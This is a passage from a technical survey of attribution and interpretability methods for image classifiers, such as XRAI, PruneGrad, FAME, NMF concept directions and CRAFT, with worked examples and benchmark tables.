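| Confidence lost when only the top 15% of pixels remain | 30.9% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Seconds per image | 9.21 | 0.019 | 26.08 |

SISE beat RISE on every measure and took about a third of the time. Its advantage over Grad-CAM was smaller and did not include overlap, and it took almost 500 times as long as Grad-CAM.

SISE spends much of that time on channels that hardly matter. When it kept only channels with at least 30% of the largest average gradient, the time fell to 2.18 seconds and the scores barely changed. With a 50% threshold, it took 0.65 seconds, but the loss of confidence rose to 33.3%. At 75%, the loss reached 38.8%, which is worse than Grad-CAM's.

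The last step also limits what SISE can recover, because early layers can sharpen the map within the area that the last block highlights but can't add anything outside it. If the last layer's wide receptive fields put that area in the wrong place, the sharp detail in the finished map will be misplaced too.

### Grouping the pixels themselves

A method can also group pixels directly in the image, so that no cells need to be projected back onto it. It can then add up the existing pixel attributions in each group, or hide each group and measure how the output changes. The results can differ, because hiding a group can reveal evidence that no single-pixel test would find. For example, if a score is the larger of two pixel values and the values are equal, hiding either pixel changes nothing, but hiding both removes the whole score.

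The simplest groups are fixed square patches. The researcher chooses their size and where the grid starts, without looking at the image. All the groups have the same area, so their totals are easy to compare, but moving the grid by a few pixels can change the scores. In Shi and colleagues' test with planted pictures, hiding patches worked best when the planted picture fitted the grid.

LIME uses superpixels, which a segmentation algorithm draws from the colours of the image. The algorithm's settings determine how many there are. Superpixels are easier to read than squares because their edges tend to follow visible outlines. But the algorithm doesn't use any information from the network, so it may merge a dark animal with its shadow even if the network treats them differently. Superpixels also vary in size, so ranking them by total score can give a different order from ranking them by average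 score per pixel. A region of 100 pixels with a total of 10 ranks above a region of 10 pixels with a total of 5, but it ranks below it by average, at 0.1 against 0.5.

XRAI reduces the dependence on any one segmentation. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, designed it after finding that integrated gradients can give zero to one of two equally important pixels, although their combined attribution is correct. It segments the image six times, from fine to coarse, and widens each segment by 5 pixels so that it includes its own edges. It then computes integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline, because a black baseline alone gives no attribution to black pixels. Starting from an empty selection, XRAI repeatedly adds the segment with the highest gain:

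gain(s) = (sum of attributions in the part of s not yet selected) / (area of that part)

XRAI ranks segments by the order in which they join the selection. The possible groups of pixels come from the image, and XRAI uses the attributions to choose among them. For their published results, Kapishnikov and colleagues used a variant that averages over the whole enlarged selection.

They tested the rankings by starting with a blurred image and sharpening the highest-ranked areas first. The score is the area under a curve that plots the label's probability, relative to its probability for the original image, against the amount of information in the partly sharpened image.

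| | XRAI | Integrated gradients, same baselines | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening test, ResNet-50 | 0.749 | 0.575 | 0.760 |
| Sharpening test, Inception | 0.720 | 0.601 | 0.703 |
| Localisation (AUC) | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.742 |

XRAI and integrated gradients start from the same pixel attributions here, so the difference between them is due to grouping, but some of it may reflect the tests. The sharpening test measures information by the size of the compressed image file, and scattered sharp pixels probably take up more space than a connected region. XRAI also scores better on localisation because of its neat outlines, but these come from the segmentation algorithm and would be just as neat if the network had used only part of the object.

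*Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) notes that other attribution methods can also supply the scores. XRAI's grouping is therefore a separate step that can follow almost any pixel attribution method.

Hierarchical splitting uses the network's responses to choose the groups. A simple version hides each half of the image in turn, keeps the half with the larger effect, and splits it again. Eight rounds narrow a 224 × 224 image to a 14 × 14 square in 16 runs of the network, while hiding every such square in turn would take 256 runs. The search can go wrong in the early rounds, when the groups are large. If a half contains strong evidence both for and against the label, its total effect may be close to zero, and the search will discard it.

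More recently, researchers have used segmentation models, such as Meta's Segment Anything, to draw the groups. These are separate networks trained to outline objects and their parts. An explanation can then assign one score to a whole dog or wheel, which is far easier to read than a list of patches. However, the groups follow the segmentation model's object boundaries, which may not match the features the classifier uses. If the classifier relies on the texture of the fur or a strip of grass beside the paws, a single score for "dog" or "grass" will not show this.

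### When a group mixes relevant and irrelevant pixels

Suppose an image has 4 × 4 pixels and the score is a simple sum of contributions. The four pixels in the middle contribute 1 each, and the others contribute nothing:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A grid of four 2 × 2 patches cuts the object into quarters. Each patch contains one relevant pixel and correctly scores 1, but the resulting map makes every part of the image look equally important. A superpixel that follows the object's outline would score 4, and the rest of the image would score 0.

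Now suppose the segmentation merges the object with the top row. The group's total is still 4, but its average falls from 1 to 0.5 per pixel, and the map colours four irrelevant pixels as brightly as the relevant ones. If the top row instead counts against the label, at −1 per pixel, the total is 0 and the group looks irrelevant, although it contains all the evidence for and against the label.

Kapishnikov and colleagues give a similar example with a cat and a dog. Revealing the cat raises the output for "cat" from almost 0 to 1, and revealing the dog as well lowers it to 0.6. Separate groups for the cat and the dog would score 1 and −0.4, but a single group for both would score 0.6, which hides the dog's negative effect.

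XRAI can avoid this if at least one of its six segmentations separates the two kinds of pixels. In the 4 × 4 image, a segment containing only the object has an average of 1, so XRAI selects it first. XRAI then calculates the gain of the segment that merges the object with the top row using only its remaining pixels, the top row, which average −1. If all six segmentations merge the object with the top row, adding up the attributions can't separate them.

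## Keeping only a few features, after training or by training

Grouping merges features, which can obscure what each one does. The alternative is to leave the features unmerged and report only a few. SISE does this in one of its steps, but other methods keep far fewer features, in one case only a single channel.

### Ranking features one at a time

The simplest approach scores every feature separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, but many of these can be near-duplicates. *Less is More* starts from concept relevance propagation (CRP), which makes a separate pixel map for each channel, or about 8,000 maps per image for ResNet-34. The study compares these maps with hand-drawn outlines of the marks that bird experts use to identify a species, such as white wing stripes, on 300 photographs of five species.

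The ten top-ranked channels matched the experts' marks much worse than the top 300 did, partly because the score counts only the best-matching map for each mark, so 300 maps have more chances to match than ten. But ten maps made by combining the top 300 channels also did better than the ten top-ranked ones. The top-ranked channels tended to highlight the same part of the bird.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, rank single activations instead of channels. For one image X, they look for a mask M of zeros and ones that switches off most of the network's activations but hardly changes its output:

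minimise |f(X, M) − f(X)|, with at most κ ones in M

Here κ is the number of activations to keep. Trying every mask is impossible, so the method, called PruneGrad, estimates the effect of removing each activation nᵢ on its own as |nᵢ · ∂f/∂nᵢ| and removes those with the smallest values. (RectGrad applies its threshold to a similar product.) The attribution map is then the gradient of the pruned network with respect to the pixels. PruneGrad needs only two backward passes.

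On ResNet-50, Khakzar and colleagues removed about 70% of the activations by allowing the output to change by 15% on average. Pruning beyond 80% changed the output substantially. About half of the activations can be removed without changing the output at all, presumably because most of those are already zero after the ReLU. Removing 70% of roughly 9.1 million activations still leaves 2.7 million, so PruneGrad can clean up a pixel map, but it keeps too many activations for a person to read.

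The maps seem to improve. When Khakzar and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, PruneGrad's ranking disturbed the output less than the other methods' rankings did. Replacing the trained weights with random ones changed PruneGrad's maps about as much as it changed plain gradient maps, so the maps depend on what the network has learned. In the ROAR retraining test, PruneGrad beat the other pixel-level methods but not Grad-CAM. Only a version that explains a late layer did better. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that removing pixels according to PruneGrad's grainy maps leaves parts of the object visible, so the retrained network can still recognise it.

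Evaluating activations one at a time can also fail badly when they are redundant. Suppose the score is min(A + B, 1) and both A and B are 1. A small change to either one has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the method prunes both, which drops the score from 1 to 0. Measuring the effect of removing each activation separately wouldn't help, because removing only A or only B leaves the score at 1.

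### Choosing channels that predict a class together

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, choose channels jointly. For every training image, they reduce each channel to one number, the square root of its summed squared activations. They rescale these numbers within each layer, so that layers with many channels don't dominate, and join them into one long list. A regression then predicts the image's label from the list:

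minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², with ‖wⱼ‖₁ ≤ μ for every class j

X contains the channel responses for all the images, L contains the correct labels as zeros and ones, and wⱼ contains the weights for class j. ‖wⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of these weights. The lasso limits this sum for each class, so a channel gets a non-zero weight only if it improves the prediction more than other channels would with the same amount of weight. Most weights end up at exactly zero, and the method selects the channels whose weights do not.

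With μ = 10, this left 46 to 248 features on four datasets when every layer was eligible, and 28 to 180 when only convolutional layers were. A larger μ keeps more channels, including specialised ones that help with rare examples of a class. To explain a new image, Oramas and colleagues multiply its channel responses by the predicted class's weights and show a heat map for each of the largest products.

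In a test of the selection, setting the chosen channels to zero reduced accuracy more than removing random channels from the same layers. Accuracy dropped further when the selection included units from fully connected layers, which methods such as Grad-CAM normally leave out.

This test shows that the network needs the selected channels, but not that those channels are enough. To show that, one would have to keep them and remove all the others. Oramas and colleagues found that their regression could recognise the classes from few channels, but the regression is a new classifier with its own weights, trained on the correct labels rather than the network's scores. A channel that responds to grass may help the regression predict "cow" even if the network gives grass no weight for that label.

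The selection also loses some detail. Reducing a channel to one number discards where it responded, so the heat maps must recover this position afterwards. Oramas and colleagues make the heat maps with guided backpropagation. They argue that its tendency to reconstruct the image matters less here, because the heat map only has to show where a chosen channel responds.

### Following a path through the network

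A third way to select units is to require that they connect to one another. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding up only the open paths that run through the selected units.

The selection starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, the algorithm does the following:

1. Multiply each unit's activation by its weight towards every label, counting only connections through the units already selected.
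2. Apply softmax across the labels, to see how strongly each unit favours the label in question over the others.
3. Keep the highest-ranked units, up to a maximum number called the width, and drop any whose value is no higher than one divided by the number of labels.

The depth is the number of layers that the path covers. Below the path, the explanation uses the whole network.

The best width depends on the depth of the path. In the method's own tests, a few units were enough to account for the whole object when the path covered only the last few layers, and a greater width made the explanation worse because it added less significant units. When the path ran through many layers, a greater width could improve the explanation, so selecting fewer features is not always better.

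Lim and colleagues tested their method with VGG-16 on ten ImageNet classes. Its insertion score was 0.936, slightly above Guided Grad-CAM's 0.928 and integrated gradients' 0.926. Its deletion score was 0.179, slightly worse than integrated gradients' 0.176. These are small differences on a small set of classes. The method can also start separate paths from different units near the output. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ears.

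An example from the same study shows what a narrow path leaves out. A small network has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4 and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) = 1

A second ReLU is open here and can be left out, so the output is h₁ − h₂ + 1 = 3. A positive output means the positive class. A path of width 1 keeps h₁ and drops h₂, the feature that counts against the class. The explanation is then x₂ − x₁, which gives attributions of 4 to x₂ and −1 to x₁.

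Lim and colleagues consider this more consistent than an explanation that mixes evidence for and against the class. But the full network is not sensitive to x₂ at this point because the effects of h₁ and h₂ cancel, so raising x₂ from 4 to 5 leaves the output at 3. x₂ does contribute to the output, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 2, from 3 to 1, not by 4. The path overstates the evidence because it omits the opposing unit.

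### When two channels carry the same information

The main objection to sparse selection concerns duplicates. Suppose channels A and B always respond equally to stripes, and the network's score for "stripe" is A + B. An image with A = B = 3 scores 6. A regression can reproduce this score in several ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Predicted score | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
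| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The lasso scores all of these equally, so a tiny difference in the data can decide which one it selects. If B's responses are 1% stronger in one sample of training images, a weight of 1.98 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, and a tight limit on total weight puts all of it on B. In another sample, A may be 1% stronger and get all the weight. The two samples would then produce explanations with different channels for the same network. Methods that rank features separately have the opposite fault, since they keep both A and B and use two places for the same information.

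Either choice also misleads readers about what the network depends on. If the explanation names only A, a reader would expect the network to fail without it. But setting A to zero still leaves "stripe" with a score of 3, so if the next-highest class scores 2, the network still answers "stripe".

Such overlaps are probably common in real networks, because activations vary in far fewer ways than there are channels. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show how much a network can do with its other channels. They searched for sets of pixels that keep a label's score high when a plain colour replaces the rest of the image, which in effect optimises the insertion score.

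They then checked whether these pixels produced the label in the same way as the original image. In the last convolutional block, they switched off one channel after another, each time choosing the one whose loss lowered the label's probability most, until the probability for the original image had at least halved. With those channels still off, they repeated the insertion test and calculated

ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with the channels on

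A high ρ means that the selected pixels don't need the channels behind the original prediction. These are the results for ImageNet:

| | Insertion, VGG-16 | ρ, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | ρ, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Optimised pixels | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Optimised pixels, with activations kept close to the original | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |

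The optimised pixels had by far the best insertion scores, but they kept about 80% of those scores when the channels that had supported the original prediction were switched off. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG-16 hardly affected any method, so the drop for Grad-CAM and RISE comes from losing the channels that had supported the prediction.

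In another test, they started from a black picture and optimised it towards each label in turn. ResNet-50 gave the requested label 97% of the time, although the black picture contained no evidence for any label. Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move an activation further from its value in the original image. The strictest version produced the last row of the table and reduced the success rate on black pictures to 0.1%.

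Zhang and McMillan tested pixel maps, not methods that select channels, but their result weakens a common argument for selection. If an output is preserved when a method discards most of the features, the remaining features are sufficient for that output, but they may produce it differently from the original network. This doubt applies to PruneGrad, for example, which chooses its pruning level by how much the output changes. The measure ρ is also limited, because switching channels off can put a network into a state that no real image would cause, and because there is no agreed value above which an explanation counts as rerouted.

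### Pixel sets that come with a proof

Testing a selection on a few altered images leaves open what would happen on others. Formal methods instead prove that a set of pixels is sufficient. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, do this with Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations, which have nothing to do with Feature Activation Map Explanation, the other method abbreviated to FAME. A set of pixels is sufficient if the network gives the same label to every image that

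- has exactly the original values at the pixels in the set, and
- differs from the original by at most ε at every other pixel.

The set of all pixels is always sufficient, so the aim is to free as many pixels as possible. A sufficient set is minimal if freeing any one of its pixels would break the guarantee. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest. In a three-feature example from Boumazouza and colleagues, {x₂, x₃} is minimal because neither feature is sufficient alone, but x₁ is sufficient by itself.

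Checking every possible image is impossible, so the method computes a linear upper limit on how far each rival label's score could get ahead. Let bᵢ be this limit for rival i when no pixel changes. It is negative if the rival is provably behind. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that pixel j can add by varying within ε. Freeing a set of pixels F is safe if

bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival i, summing over the pixels j in F

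Each rival therefore has a budget of −bᵢ, and each freed pixel uses up part of it. In an example from the paper, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20:

| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost against rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| j₁ | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| j₂ | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| j₃ | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The method first frees j₃, the pixel that uses the least budget, and then j₁. Together they use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing j₂ as well would bring the first total to 12, so j₂ stays fixed and is the explanation.

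Because the effects of dropping features add up, this method can't wrongly drop two features when either is dispensable but not both, as PruneGrad can. It can still choose arbitrarily between duplicates. If fixing either A or B guarantees the label, {A} and {B} are both valid minimal sets, and the proof holds for whichever one the method returns.

The limits are conservative, so at first the method often misses pixels it could safely free. It tightens them by assuming that only a few more pixels vary at once, frees the pixels it can, then recalculates the limits and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one by one. The result is minimal under these approximate limits, but an exact method might free more pixels.

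Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an exact method, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives averages per image:

| | Features kept, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX+ | Features kept, FAME | Time, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
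| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME was always faster than VeriX+, and on three of the four networks it also kept fewer features. It can keep fewer than an exact method because VeriX+ finds a minimal set, not necessarily the smallest one. The explanation for the convolutional MNIST network is still long, at 122 of the 784 pixels.

These networks are tiny, and the convolutional ones have only about a thousand activations each. The largest network in the study is a small residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers and roughly 6,000 activations. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's repeated tightening took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, leaving 548 fixed. The full procedure should free at least as many pixels, but its reported average is only 241, probably because the two averages cover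 different images.

Larger images would increase the computation. In the worst case, testing n pixels one at a time requires calculating the limits n(n + 1)/2 times, which is about 525,000 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.26 billion for a 224 × 224 image. Boumazouza and colleagues expect the number to grow more slowly in practice, but each calculation takes longer in a bigger network, and the limits become looser with depth.

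The guarantee also covers only small changes. For CIFAR-10, ε was 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range. Slightly varying a freed pixel can't change the label, but blackening it might. If no change within ε can alter the label, the sufficient set is empty, even though the network used something in the image. The method therefore explains why a prediction is stable, which is a narrower question than what the prediction is based on.

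### Training a network to use few features

The problem of dropped channels would go away if the network couldn't use them. A sparse final layer achieves this for the last step of the decision. ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 channel averages and 1,000 labels, so its final layer has 2,048,000 weights. Training can push most of these to zero by adding a penalty to the usual classification error:

minimise classification error + λ Σ |w|

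A larger λ leaves fewer non-zero weights. Another option is to limit the number of non-zero weights per label in advance. With five per label, only 5,000 of the two million weights would remain, and each label's score would be an exact sum of five terms plus a constant. Comparing two labels would involve at most ten channels.

This uses the same kind of penalty as the regression by Oramas and colleagues, but here the sparse model makes the decision itself. If features A and B are duplicates and training leaves only A with a weight, the choice of A may still have been arbitrary. But the label's score now uses A and not B, so removing A will have the effect that the explanation implies.

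Discarding channels may remove useful information. Training the earlier layers further can move some of this information into the remaining channels, but each of these may then respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes it harder to name. The sparse layer also reduces the number of channels only in the last step. Each of the five channels still depends on millions of activations in earlier layers, so a pixel map for one of them can be as noisy as before.

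Pears and Sharma (2025), in *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduce the number of active channels much further, for tasks with only two labels. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last convolutional layers to tell men from women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, or cats from dogs. After retraining, nearly all of the 512 channels in the final convolutional layer were zero for every image. For CelebA, they report three active channels in one place and two in another, but name only two, 106 and 423. For cats and dogs, they report two.

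They then turned the active channels into rules:

1. Enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image and keep the brightest 5%.
2. Draw a rectangle around each bright region.
3. Record the rectangle's area, perimeter and aspect ratio, and which quarters of the image it touches.
4. Train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label from these measurements.

The tree for cats and dogs uses only channel 94. It classifies an image as "dog" if the rectangle's aspect ratio is above 0.644 or its area is above 757.5, and as "cat" otherwise. This rule was correct for 87.6% of the images, compared with 93.1% for the network. On CelebA, the tree's accuracy was 89.6%. The network was more accurate there than on cats and dogs, so the tree was at least 3.5 percentage points behind it.

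Pears and Sharma compared the active channels with larger random selections of channels from the original VGG-16, and the active channels gave much better accuracy. But the random channels came from a network that had not been retrained for the task, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of selecting channels from the benefit of retraining them.

The rules are short enough to follow easily, but they may not explain the network. Pears and Sharma infer from the tree's accuracy that it is faithful to the network, but they don't report how often the two agree. On cats and dogs, the network misclassifies 6.9% of images and the tree 12.4%. If both figures come from the same images, the two could disagree on between 5.5% and 19.3% of them.

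The names in the rules are also interpretations. Pears and Sharma read the rectangle as the animal's face, so a small area means a small face. But if the cut-off always keeps 5% of a 128 × 128 image, the bright area always totals about 819 pixels, and a rectangle smaller than 757.5 pixels would usually mean that this area had split into several pieces. The rule would still classify the images equally well, but the explanation about small faces would be wrong.

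## Combining many features into fewer concept directions

Selecting a few channels works best when channels and meanings match one to one. Suppose that in a layer with three channels, dog ears produce activations proportional to (2, 1, 0) and car wheels produce ones proportional to (1, 0, 2). Ears of strength 3 give (6, 3, 0) and wheels of strength 6 give (6, 0, 12). The first channel is 6 in both cases, so its value alone doesn't distinguish ears from wheels, and ears also activate the second channel. A concept direction such as (2, 1, 0) treats the whole ear pattern as one feature, so an explanation only has to report that feature's strength.

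Real networks seem to contain both simple and mixed cases. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 directions from the last layer of ResNet-50. They measured how much each one depends on a single channel with the Hoyer score:

H(d) = (√n − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of channels, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With 2,048 channels, a direction that uses one channel scores 1, one with equal weights on 100 channels scores 0.80, and one with equal weights on all of them scores 0. Some directions scored close to 1, while others drew on many channels. Picking single channels would therefore capture some of the network's features but split others across several channels.

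### Finding the directions

Let A be a table of activations with one row for every position in every image and one column for every channel. The aim is to rebuild it approximately from a small number k of directions:

A ≈ S P

Each of the k rows of P is a direction, with one weight per channel. S contains the scores, which give the strength of each direction at each position. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that several well-known methods all minimise the squared error ‖A − SP‖² and differ in the restrictions they add:

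- Clustering (k-means) allows one score of 1 per row and sets the others to 0, so every position belongs to exactly one direction.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, P Pᵀ = I.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0.

PCA usually subtracts the average row first. No other set of k directions then gives a smaller error, but PCA's weights and scores can be negative. For example, suppose one position has ears, (2, 1, 0), and another has wheels, (1, 0, 2). After subtracting their average, PCA needs only one direction, proportional to (1, 1, −2), with a positive score for the ears and a negative one for the wheels. This direction is hard to name because it stands for "more ear and less wheel". NMF needs two directions and finds (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), apart from their scale.

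NMF requires non-negative activations. ReLU guarantees this, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that any other non-negative activation function would also work.

### ResNet-50 with ten directions

For the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 and 224 × 224 images, NMF with ten directions works as follows:

1. Write each image's 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 activations as 49 rows of 2,048.
2. Stack the rows of many images of one class. A thousand images give 49,000 rows.
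3. Factorise the table. P has 10 × 2,048 = 20,480 weights, and S has ten scores for each of the 49,000 rows.
4. Keep P fixed. For a new image, find the ten non-negative scores at each position that best rebuild its 2,048 activations.

The new image has 490 scores instead of 100,352 activations, about 205 times fewer. Each direction's 49 scores form a map of where in the image that direction is present. All the images share the table P, so its 20,480 weights need to be stored only once. A 448 × 448 image would have 1,960 scores and use the same table.

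### From directions to attributions

The scores show that a direction is present, but not whether it matters for the label. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced a method called ICE that adds this step. At ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the label's score divides exactly, as in CAM:

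score = Σₖ s̄ₖ (pₖ · w) + r̄ · w + b

Here s̄ₖ is direction k's average score over the 49 positions, pₖ · w is the dot product of the direction and the label's weights over the channels, r̄ is the average of what the directions do not rebuild, and b is a constant. Each direction's attribution is s̄ₖ (pₖ · w).

Suppose the weights for "dog" in the three-channel example are 1, 2 and −0.5. The ear direction then has a weight of 2 + 2 = 4 and the wheel direction a weight of 1 − 1 = 0. Ears of strength 3 contribute 12 to the score and wheels of strength 6 contribute nothing. A list of channel attributions would instead show 6, 0 and −6 for the wheels, which looks like evidence both for and against a dog.

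At earlier layers, the rest of the network is not linear, so ICE estimates a direction's weight by moving the activations slightly along that direction and averaging the change in the output over many examples. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last layer, where the weight is the same for every image.

Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) doesn't use the weights. It visualises the principal components of a convolutional layer's activations, usually only the first, without gradients or a label's score. For ResNet-50, this reduces an image to a single map of 49 values. The map is the same for every label. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report that it is robust to classification errors in the fully connected layers, as expected, since the method doesn't use those layers. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that Eigen-CAM doesn't reflect the contribution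 to the class prediction, so its map isn't an attribution in the sense used here.

CRAFT, short for Concept Recursive Activation Factorization, tests its directions by varying them. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start from all the images that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cut random crops from them. They average each channel over the crop before applying NMF, so a crop gets one score per direction instead of 49. To measure importance, they multiply the scores by random numbers M between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the network to get an output Y. A direction's importance is its total Sobol index:

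Tₖ = E[Var(Y | all the other M)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every direction except k is held fixed. If Y = 4M₁ + 2M₂, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If Y = M₁M₂, both are 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two directions.

Averaging over a crop discards the positions, so CRAFT has to recover them. It computes an attribution map for a direction's score just as one would for a label's score, for example with Grad-CAM. The direction's score is the solution of a small optimisation problem and has no simple formula, but its gradient follows from the conditions the solution must satisfy. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Fel and colleagues named CRAFT's two most influential directions for the image "dirt" and "ski pants", based on the crops that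 activated them most.

If a direction is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores for it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. In an experiment, people had to find the odd one out among five crops. Non-experts succeeded 61% of the time with the original directions and 67% with the finer directions from the second factorisation. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, which was not statistically significant.

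### Directions that miss the deciding part

The directions can give a small reconstruction error and still omit the feature that decides the label. For example, two species of bird might differ only in a red spot on the head. Channel A responds to the brightness of the background and has a standard deviation of 10 across the images. Channel B responds to the spot and is 3 for the first species and 1 for the second, so its standard deviation is 1. The network ignores A, and the first species' score minus the second's is 4 × (B − 2), which is +4 for images of the first species and −4 for images of the second.

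If A and B are uncorrelated, the first principal component is channel A, which accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance. Rebuilding the activations from this component alone replaces B with its average of 2. The lead becomes 0 for every bird, so the network can no longer tell the species apart.

The way to detect this is to put the reconstruction back into the network. Zhang and colleagues measure how often the predicted label stays the same, and how much the score changes:

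relative error = Σ |F(x) − F̂(x)| / Σ |F(x)|

where F is the original output and F̂ is the output from the rebuilt activations. In the bird example, using the lead as the output, the relative error is 100%. For single images, the term r̄ · w in ICE's formula shows exactly how much of the score is missing.

They ran this check on ResNet-50 with 5 to 50 directions per class. PCA preserved the output best, NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of directions grew, and clustering was worst. With 30 or more directions from PCA or NMF, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2–5%. The check on labels was fairly lenient, because only the top five classes counted as candidates.

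In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) compressed a layer of VGG-19 with 4,096 activations into five features for each of 200 bird species. They then replaced the species' score with an estimate from the five features. When the compression was trained only to rebuild the activations, the network's decision stayed the same for 69.3% of test images. Training it to reproduce the score as well raised this to at least 99.98%. On photographs of rooms, the same change raised it from 88.4% to 93–95%.

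An explanation can also pass the check and still omit a feature. Fel, Boutin and colleagues note that PCA may overlook a dog's head if it is present in every image of the class, because a constant feature adds no variance. If PCA subtracts the average first, adding the average back restores the head's contribution to the output. The network then still predicts the same label, even though no direction in the explanation represents the head.

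### Whether a second run finds the same directions

To measure stability, Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted directions from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the most similar ones and compared each pair by angle. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, averaged over ten classes. Lower is better in both columns.

| | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |
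| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Clustering | 0.66 | 0.08 |

PCA was the most accurate method and by far the least stable. One likely reason is that two components often explain almost the same amount of variance. If they explain 5.0% and 4.9% of it, a slightly different sample can swap them or rotate both within the plane they span. The reconstruction hardly changes because the plane stays the same, but a reader would see two new features.

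NMF results also vary because the method usually has more than one solution. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that its random starting values make the result different at every run. Anyone who uses NMF should therefore run it several times and report only the directions that recur. Newer methods have the same problem, and *Archetypal SAE* (2025) makes stability a design goal for finding concepts in large vision models.

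This instability resembles the arbitrary choice between duplicate channels in sparse selection. When two channels always respond together, one direction can include both, so combining removes the need to choose between them. However, there is still a choice between equally good sets of directions.

### What people can do with the directions

The most faithful directions are not the easiest to understand. Zhang and colleagues showed 157 people an image with one direction's area highlighted and asked them which of five sets of example images showed the same direction, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each method had ten directions per class.

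| Correct matches | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but better than clustering only on Inception V3. Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, which probably inflates the scores of the methods that people found hardest. On ImageNet, people were about as confident with PCA's directions on ResNet-50 as with NMF's (both 78%), although they were right half as often with PCA's. Colin and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor guide to understanding.

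Matching images shows that a direction has a consistent appearance, but people can do it without knowing how the network uses the direction. The test of CRAFT required participants to predict the network's output for new images, after studying other images with the network's predictions and an explanation. Each score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanation helped.

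| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without its maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE, which clusters image segments | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

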